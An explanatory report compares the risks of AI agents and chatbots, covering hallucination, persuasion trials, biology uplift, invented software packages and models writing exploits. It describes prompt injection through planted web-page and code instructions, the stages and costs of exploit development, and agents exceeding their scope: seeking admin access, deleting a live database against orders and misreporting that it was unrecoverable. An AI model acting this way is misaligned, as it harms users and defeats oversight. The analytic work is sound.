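# Risks from AI agents and from chatbots: exploit writing, planning and deception

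## What makes a model an agent rather than a chatbot?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. Most people know these models as chatbots, which answer a question and then do nothing until the person types again. In the past few years, developers have also connected models to tools, such as web browsers, command lines and email accounts, and let them carry on from step to step towards a goal. Such a system is usually called an AI agent. Researchers and governments disagree about whether agents bring a different class of risk from chatbots or the same risks at higher speed.

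If someone asks whether a server is secure, a chatbot may list the common weaknesses of web servers, explain how to find out which software version is running and recommend a scanning program. The person must then run the scan, interpret the output and come back with it. An agent runs the scan itself. If the scan finds an old program with a known vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that could let someone do what its owner does not allow, the agent can write an exploit, which is code or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect such as control of the machine. It runs the exploit, reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* (2026) draws the same contrast between a system that suggests a possible bug and one that writes code to test the suggestion.

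### The agent loop

*Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". For the server request, the loop runs as follows.

1. The user states the goal. A surrounding program, which developers call a harness or scaffold, passes the goal to the model together with a description of the available tools.
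2. The model produces text. This can be an answer for the user, or a request in a fixed format for one of the tools, for example to scan a certain address for open ports.
3. The harness reads the request and runs the tool. The model executes nothing itself.
4. The harness adds the result to the text that the model works from, whether the result is a list of open ports or an error message.
5. The model produces its next output from this longer text, and the cycle starts again at step 2.

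The growing text is the agent's memory within a task. Long tasks can involve more text than a model can take in at once, so some agents also save notes to a file or database and retrieve them later. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of a tool request, or when the harness stops it. Anthropic mentions a maximum number of rounds as a common stopping rule. An agent can also pause for a person's judgement when it meets an obstacle.

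Much of the practical difference between an agent and a chatbot comes from step 4. If a chatbot guesses wrong about the server, it can't correct the guess until a person reports back, whereas an agent gets the correction from the server. The gap between steps 2 and 3 matters for safety because every action passes through the harness there, so a person or a program can inspect the request and refuse it.

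Definitions of "agent" vary. Anthropic uses the word only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and calls a system a "workflow" if a developer's code fixes the order of steps in advance. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also requires that human oversight be much less frequent than the agent's actions. Under that condition, a system is not an agent while its user approves every command, but becomes one when the user turns approvals off. Since the software is otherwise the same, it seems better to call the system an agent in both cases, with different amounts of oversight.

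### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own levels for self-driving. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels and define each by the role left to the user. Applied to the server request, they look like this:

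| Level | User's role | What happens with the server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the inspection and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as one scan |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the inspection and asks the user for facts and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only before certain risky steps, such as running an exploit |
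| 5 | Observer | The agent does the whole job while the user can only monitor it |

In their example, Feng and colleagues keep the model, the tools and the computer the same across all five levels. The developer therefore chooses how much autonomy to give a model, and even a capable model can run at level 1. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that can browse, write files and run code but keeps asking its user for guidance has low autonomy and high agency.

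*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, points out that most agents in use sit below the top of such scales. Antonino Vaccaro, a professor of business ethics, told Live Science that people should be wary of the word "autonomous", since AI models follow objectives that developers or users have set. His objection is about where the goal comes from, whereas the five levels measure how much a person takes part once the goal is set. An agent can therefore reach level 5 with a goal that came entirely from its user.

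An agent's level of autonomy in practice may differ from its level on paper. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, when the default settings required users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, which suggests that many had stopped vetting each step and instead watched for problems.

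Users who did keep the permission prompts approved 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands. Anthropic also had a research vendor run a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The exact percentages may not carry over to real work, because the testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic was defending a decision to replace the prompts with an automated check. But a user who has clicked through fifty prompts is close to just observing the agent, even though they still formally approve every step.

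### One model, two uses

"Agent" and "chatbot" describe two uses of a model. The same weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that make up the model) can answer a question in a chat window and then direct a scan of a server. The two uses differ in the harness, the tools and the permissions. According to *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a standalone language model has only a "textual impact" and no resources beyond the computation that produces its answer, while an agent can change its surroundings directly and may control computing power, data or money. It takes little work to turn a chatbot into an agent. Anthropic tells developers that they can build many agent patterns in a few lines of code.

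So a fair comparison has to consider both ability and access. A command line will not do much to help a model that cannot recognise a flaw in a program, and Anthropic links the spread of agents to improvements in planning, reliable tool use and recovery from errors. But even an excellent model in a bare chat window can reach only its reader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, names three features of a deployment that affect the danger of losing control of an AI system: how critical the connected systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what its operators authorise it to do. These features also matter for more ordinary accidents, since a mediocre model with an administrator's password to a hospital network may do more damage than a brilliant model without one.

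Public discussion often doesn't distinguish the agent loop from the model inside it. Dray Agha of the security company Huntress told Live Science that the "game-changer" was the shift from conversational to agentic models. But the systems now in the news have better models than the chatbots of a few years ago as well as the loop, so comparing an early chatbot with a current agent doesn't show how much each contributes to the difference.

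### Four routes to harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society. Comparing agents with chatbots requires dividing the first two categories further, because who could have prevented a harm depends on how it happened.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model. In the example, the person asking may want to break into somebody else's server. A chatbot can give that person instructions but leaves them to do the work, while an agent can do part or all of it.

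Honest errors can cause harm that nobody intends. The best-known kind is hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact without aiming to mislead. If a chatbot hallucinates that a server's software is up to date, the server's owner may leave a vulnerability unpatched. If an agent acts on the same false statement, it may change the wrong setting and take the server down. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes files in active use because their names match the word "old". They argue that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, while an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices. However, people sometimes act on a chatbot's false answers without checking them.

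An unsanctioned action is one an agent takes outside the scope its operator intended, without anyone asking for it. It need not involve a factual mistake. Anthropic describes two cases from its own offices. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to take on a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked both. Each step would have served the task, but nobody had authorised it. Deception can make unsanctioned actions harder to detect. It means causing someone to hold a false belief because that belief serves the goal being pursued, as when an agent hides a forbidden step from its operator to finish the job. Telling deception from plain error requires evidence of why the agent made the false statement,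 beyond the statement itself.

The last route is hijacking by a third party, most often through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads and the model follows them as if they came from its user. An attacker might plant an instruction on the server's web page for any visiting agent to send its passwords to a certain address. The attack works because language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text, and agents routinely read other people's text. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which such attacks succeeded about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4, a 2023 model.

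Newer figures show how much the success of an attack depends on the setup around the model. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 hidden-instruction scenarios ten times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the attacker's instructions in 19.03% of attempts when it had full access to the computer, and in 5.83% when an automated reviewer vetted its actions. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's own reviewer switched on. Anthropic commissioned and published the test, which is a reason for caution about the ranking of the two companies. The drop from 19% to 6% is more informative because it compares the same model under two setups.

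### Three tests

Whichever route harm takes, three questions help to decide whether an agent has changed the risk or merely the setting.

A chatbot's output usually causes harm only if a person acts on it, and that person takes time, may have doubts and sometimes has moral objections. There are exceptions, such as a conversation that deepens a vulnerable user's harmful beliefs, where the reader is also the victim. An agent can cause harm without a person acting on its output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats agents' ability to act directly on the systems they connect to as the one important difference from earlier generative AI. Whether a person is still needed depends on the deployment. An agent that is only allowed to scan a server and write a report leaves the next step to a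 person.

Whether a check can stop an agent in time depends on how fast the agent acts, whether its actions can be reversed, and how good the check is. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 73% had some form of human involvement and 0.8% were irreversible. Anthropic's own model made these classifications with little information about the wider systems, and some of the actions may have been simulated. If the estimate is right, about 8,000 of the sampled actions were irreversible. Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest, which Anthropic attributes partly to the difficulty of approving each step when there are many. Checks can also be automated. In the study of dangerous commands, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw, far more than the testers did, but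 let about one in nine through.

One way to distinguish an agent's risks from a chatbot's is to ask whether the harm grows with computing power or with the number of skilled people. Breaking into servers used to require skilled people, who are limited in number. A chatbot can teach more people or save an expert some time, but someone still has to spend hours on each attack. If an agent can complete the attack alone, one person can run a hundred copies of it, and the cost of computing limits the number of attacks. Agha told Live Science that the threat lies in human malice, "supercharged by AI scale and speed". That description fits an agent that needs one instruction and no further help. It fits much less well if an expert has to rescue the agent every few steps, because the number of attacks then still depends on the number of experts. Harm from chatbots can also grow with computing power,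 since a model that only writes text can produce thousands of fraudulent emails, and sending them takes no great skill.

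## What harm do chatbots do, and what changes when the same faults sit in an agent?

Chatbots have been in mass use since late 2022, and their harms now appear in court decisions, lawsuits and controlled trials. Some of that harm starts with a hallucination, and some comes from a chatbot competently doing what its user asked. An agent has both problems, and it can also act on a false statement before anyone reads it.

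### Why models make things up

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts it to answer questions well, largely by rewarding good answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to a separate cause in each stage.

Pretraining leads models to give false answers because many facts follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns and every page of text gives examples, but nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

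To show that such errors are not a quirk of one model, they compare writing with an easier job, which is judging whether a given statement is true. A language model can do the easier job too, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement, and one can count as "true" whatever gets more than a certain probability. If the model sorts statements badly, some false ones must have a good deal of probability, and the model will sometimes produce them when it writes. The paper proves that, roughly,

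error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging.

The exact version subtracts two terms from the right-hand side. One is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, such as a birthday question with 364 wrong dates. The other is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, which pretraining encourages.

For facts without a pattern, the minimum error rate depends on how many of them appear only once in the training text. That number helps estimate how many facts never appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining, even if every sentence in the text is true.

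Hallucination is still avoidable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of AI models give developers a reason to train models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a 25% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so a developer who wants a high score will train the model to guess. If the test instead deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, the guess earns 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 points on average, and the model scores higher by declining, which still earns 0.

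If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want test makers to state such a threshold in the instructions. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining.

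The argument about pretraining is a proof and holds as far as its assumptions do. The argument about post-training is plausible but relies on reasoning about incentives, and the paper reports no experiment in which changing the scoring reduced hallucination. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which knows how developers use these tests but also has some interest in blaming hallucination on tests that the whole industry uses.

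### How often current models hallucinate

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, penalises wrong answers in its test of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a model can lower its rate by declining to answer. In early November 2026, the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

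Some leading models do far worse. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of the questions correctly, but its net score of 46 (right answers minus wrong ones) implies that it answered 22% wrongly. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Carbon ranks below Fable on accuracy but above it on net score. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2, although a model that knew of the penalty might guess less. Kalai and colleagues complain that developers who look only at accuracy miss this difference.

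The test is deliberately hard, and its makers removed questions that had become too easy, so these rates are a poor guide to performance on everyday queries. It also measures recall, whereas many chatbots can now look things up. Search helps, but a model can still misread or embellish what it finds. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with built-in search still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are now some generations old. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model trained to guess will still guess when its search finds nothing useful.

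### Harm that passes through a reader

Courts have the best records of what happens when people rely on hallucinations, because judges check citations and publish what they find. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions from around the world, listed 1,455 cases in May 2026, up from 116 a year earlier (Willison, 2025). *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026) put the count at more than 2,000 in late October 2026. The United States alone had 574 cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

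More people are using chatbots for legal work, and judges now know what to look for, so the rise doesn't show that models are getting worse. But apart from a few judgment calls, Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database misses every false citation that nobody noticed.

The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which the court found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself, and two of his later filings also contained false citations. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a decision on its merits. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Invented facts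 can be worse than invented citations. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony in the appeal, and that the state's high court fined the lawyer who submitted it.

A lawyer had to sign each of these documents, and an opponent or a judge then had days or weeks to look up the references. The harm occurred because the lawyers missed the faulty references, but opponents or judges found them later and kept it from growing.

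When someone in distress talks to a chatbot alone, nobody else reads its replies. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. His mother sued the company, which agreed to settle in January 2026. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

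These are contested claims from lawsuits, and it is hard to establish what causes any one suicide. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that comes to more than a million people. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed. A chatbot can do damage in such a conversation by agreeing too readily, even if it says nothing false.

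### Harm without a mistake

Persuasion is another danger that more accurate models would not remove. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

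The human experts were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. To help them, the researchers let them choose the policy positions, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered £1,000 to the best. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's position, compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Number taking part | Shift in points |
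|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

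So the advantage seems to come from the number of claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were wrong. Hallucinating therefore does little to make a chatbot less persuasive.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

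Most of this wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. It is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers in writing, and a political campaign would struggle to get 14 minutes of attention from most voters. Still, a campaign or a fraudster who used to need skilled persuaders can now use an AI that persuades better and pay only for the computing.

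The worry about dangerous knowledge is uplift, meaning how much better a person does with a model than with the other means available. Biosecurity specialists fear that a chatbot could teach a beginner laboratory skills useful for making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

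The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the group with models (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, a difference well within chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

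Nine completions are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models also date from mid-2025, and many participants used them little, with 40% never uploading a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. For one task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents. Hallucination was therefore an accidental safeguard in this setting, and better models will weaken it.

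The uplift looks much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised beginners' accuracy on biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different people and tasks, but the contrast suggests that a lack of manual skill held the laboratory participants back more than a lack of information did. Computer security has no such obstacle, because an agent with a command line can carry out the work itself.

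### Invented software packages

Most software uses packages, ready-made pieces of code that anyone can install from a public registry with a one-line command. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. The registries for the programming languages Python and JavaScript accept uploads from anyone with an email address and don't review a newcomer's first upload. An attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish malicious code under one of them, which is called slopsquatting.

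Joseph Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the commercial models. The commercial rate has hardly changed in two years, but Churilov chose mostly mid-sized models, so the strongest ones may do better.

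Small open models, which people can run on their own machines, still often invent package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented packages at an average rate of 24.7% for Python. One model with only 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named. Letting the models retrieve relevant information before answering cut the average to 11.5%.

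All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. The registries block some of these names, and attackers do not seem to be rushing to claim the rest. Of 2,282 invented names, people had registered 25 within about six months. One of those 25 packages is known to have contained malware, and some of the others may belong to researchers keeping attackers out. A list of the names shared by all five models had accidentally become public in the meantime. This had no visible effect on registrations, but the sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

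A chatbot's user has to type or paste the install command and may notice an odd package name, whereas an agent runs the command itself. If nobody has registered a hallucinated name, the registry returns an error and the agent tries something else, which corrects the mistake with little effort. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds, so no error prompts the agent to correct the mistake, and the malicious code may already be running.

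Churilov did not test agents, but he suggests that retrieval could remove the problem for some of them. Whether it does depends largely on what the agent looks up. Checking that a package exists doesn't help once an attacker has created it, whereas a list of packages the organisation has already approved would block both nonexistent packages and those created by attackers. Attackers have claimed few names so far, so the risk in any one task is small, but it adds up over thousands of installations that no person watches.

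### A mistaken belief and a deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

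Lemkin published the agent's explanation, in which it wrote that the database had appeared empty and that it had panicked. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, because the model generates it afterwards like any other text. But this account fits a simple error, in which the agent wrongly believed there was no data to lose. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it with the product's rollback function.

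A chatbot that made the same mistake might have written that the database looked empty and suggested a command to reset it. Lemkin could then have checked the database before running the command. Because the agent ran the command itself, he learned of the mistake only after the data was gone. His order to change nothing offered little protection because it was only text in the model's input, which the model could fail to follow, and the agent still had permission to delete the data.

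Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from those that hold live data. This limits what the agent can reach but does not make the model less likely to err. The separation would have prevented the loss whether the agent made a mistake or was under someone else's control. A model's errors can also hinder attackers. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers' agent sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

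### When text becomes a command

Prompt injection works on chatbots as well as agents. If someone asks a chatbot to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions, the chatbot may produce a slanted summary or recommend a fraudulent link. That can do harm, but only if the reader believes the summary or clicks the link. An agent that reads the same page may have a command line, a password store and permission to use both, so it could do harm without the reader doing anything further.

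In 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, demonstrated this on agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked the agents to check software from an outside source for security problems, a job that companies advertise them for. Instructions planted in the software led the agents to run the attacker's code on the user's machine, despite the products' built-in protections. If a chatbot with no tools had read the same code, the worst likely result would have been a false report that it was safe.

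AI Now concludes that developers cannot fix the flaw within the model because it comes from the basic design. It advises against any agent that reads untrusted material and can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, and it recommends keeping agents out of national security and critical infrastructure. It also considers human approval an insufficient safeguard, and the low refusal rate in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands supports this view.

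The conclusion about the flaw itself is harder to reconcile with the clean result for the Claude models in the Trajectory Labs tests. But those tests used a fixed set of scenarios, while a real attacker can keep rewriting the hidden text until a version works. AI Now's demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work. A low failure rate may be good enough for an agent that books restaurants. But an attacker needs to succeed only once against an agent that inspects hostile software on a power company's network, so AI Now's advice to withhold either the untrusted material or the ability to run code looks sound whatever the average failure rate is.

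## How far can models turn a software flaw into a working exploit?

An agent can attack software on other people's machines if it can find a flaw there and write an exploit for it. In early 2024 the best model could exploit known flaws in websites and software packages if somebody described the flaw first. By autumn 2026 the strongest models could take control of the Chrome component that runs web pages' code, with that component's defences switched on. Software makers were also using such models to find flaws, and were finding them much faster than the flaws were repaired.

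### From a flaw to control of a machine

Many serious vulnerabilities are memory errors. For example, a program sets aside a fixed space for incoming data, and if it doesn't check how much arrives, any excess overwrites the memory next to that space. Turning such an error into control of a machine takes four stages.

1. Find the flaw. This may take no more than careful reading of the program, but the reader can be wrong, because another part of the program may already limit the data.
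2. Confirm it, by constructing an input that sets off the error. The program usually crashes. Security researchers call such an input a proof of concept, and an attacker who has nothing else can do little more than shut the program down.
3. Reach it from outside. An attacker can often only send messages over a network or put up a web page, and the program may reject anything unusual long before the faulty code handles it.
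4. Gain control, by making the program carry out the attacker's instructions instead of crashing.

The stages get harder because fewer inputs work at each one. Almost any damage to memory can crash a program, but taking control requires changing particular values while the program keeps running. Defences make this harder still: operating systems load programs at random addresses, so an attacker doesn't know where anything is, and browsers run web pages in a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what a hijacked component can access. One flaw often gives an attacker only one ability, such as reading forbidden memory or altering it blindly, so a working exploit may have to combine several flaws.

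*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, went through these stages. It started from a five-line script that tripped an internal check in the developers' version of V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. On the version people use, the script produced only a harmless error message. GPT-5.4 worked out which feature of the script mattered and changed it until the ordinary version read memory it should not have read. It then tried to open a protected file directly and failed, so it gradually widened its access to memory until it could redirect the program and obtain the file. The researchers had turned off several of the browser's normal defences for this test, and with them back on, GPT-5.4 no longer gained control.

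In tests by Anthropic, models crashed software far more often than they gained full control of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document of test results released with the model in September, describes a search for new flaws from about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. Mythos 5.1 produced a crash in 78.7% of trials but gained full control of only 17 targets, about 2%. Two slightly older models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, caused crashes about as often (80.0% and 79.4%) and gained full control in 13 and 4 trials. The three models are about equally good at finding flaws but differ considerably in how well they can exploit them.

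### Testing as a filter on false claims

An agent that has a copy of the target can check its own exploit by running it and seeing whether it gives access. By contrast, a legal brief full of invented citations looks sound until somebody checks the references.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers use models to find vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and give the model a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, tests its guesses by running the program, and reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a proof of concept. A separate tool detects memory errors as the program runs. The researchers sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 of the flaws that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found in the browser,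 and all 112 were real.

In this arrangement, the model can hallucinate as much as before, but its false claims fail the test, so they only add the cost of failed attempts. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a working exploit costs *c/p* on average. If the model fails nine times out of ten, a working exploit costs ten times as much as a single attempt, which a determined attacker may be willing to pay.

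In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 made one attempt at each of 898 known flaws, at an estimated average cost of $34.55, and succeeded with 120. The total was about $31,000, or roughly $260 per working exploit with failures included. The older Opus 4.6 succeeded with only 15, at about $1,300 per working exploit. These figures leave out the cost of finding the flaws, because the benchmark supplied them. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs searching for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine remotely.

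The filter works best for memory errors, because a tool can detect them automatically. A login page that lets the wrong person in doesn't crash, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no near-perfect check for logic flaws like this. Testing also doesn't help when a model wrongly gives up. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable, and Opus 4.7 succeeded 7 times, fewer than the older Opus 4.6.

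An exploit that works on the test copy may also fail on a real machine with different settings. Carlini and colleagues expect that merely rebuilding the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, with other settings would break their published exploits. An attacker without a faithful copy has to experiment on the real target, where each failure may crash the machine or alert its owner. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, note that attackers sometimes get only one attempt, which makes reliability valuable. They describe a V8 flaw whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Claude Mythos Preview wrote one that almost always worked, using an approach that a human expert had dismissed as too complex.

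### From GPT-4 to saturated tests

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues gave agents 15 flaws that were public but that many systems had not yet repaired. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when it had the official description of each flaw, but few without it. No other model in the test exploited any.

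Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it, the reverse of the pattern in Anthropic's 2026 figures. The difference is probably due to the targets. Many of the 2024 flaws were in web software, where an attack may take only a few well-known steps once somebody has explained the flaw. Browsers and operating systems have layers of defences against exploitation, so knowing about a flaw helps an attacker much less.

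*CyberGym* (2025) covers larger software, with 1,507 real flaws from 188 projects, but it mainly tests the second stage. The agent gets a description of a flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. In the original paper, the best combination of model and harness succeeded about 20% of the time. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. By September Anthropic had dropped the benchmark because its models were too close to the maximum for the score to be informative.

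### Claude Mythos Preview and its critics

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access so that they could fix important software first.

According to Carlini and colleagues, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. Employees with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model for this. The researchers attribute the ability to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, other developers' models will gain it too as they improve.

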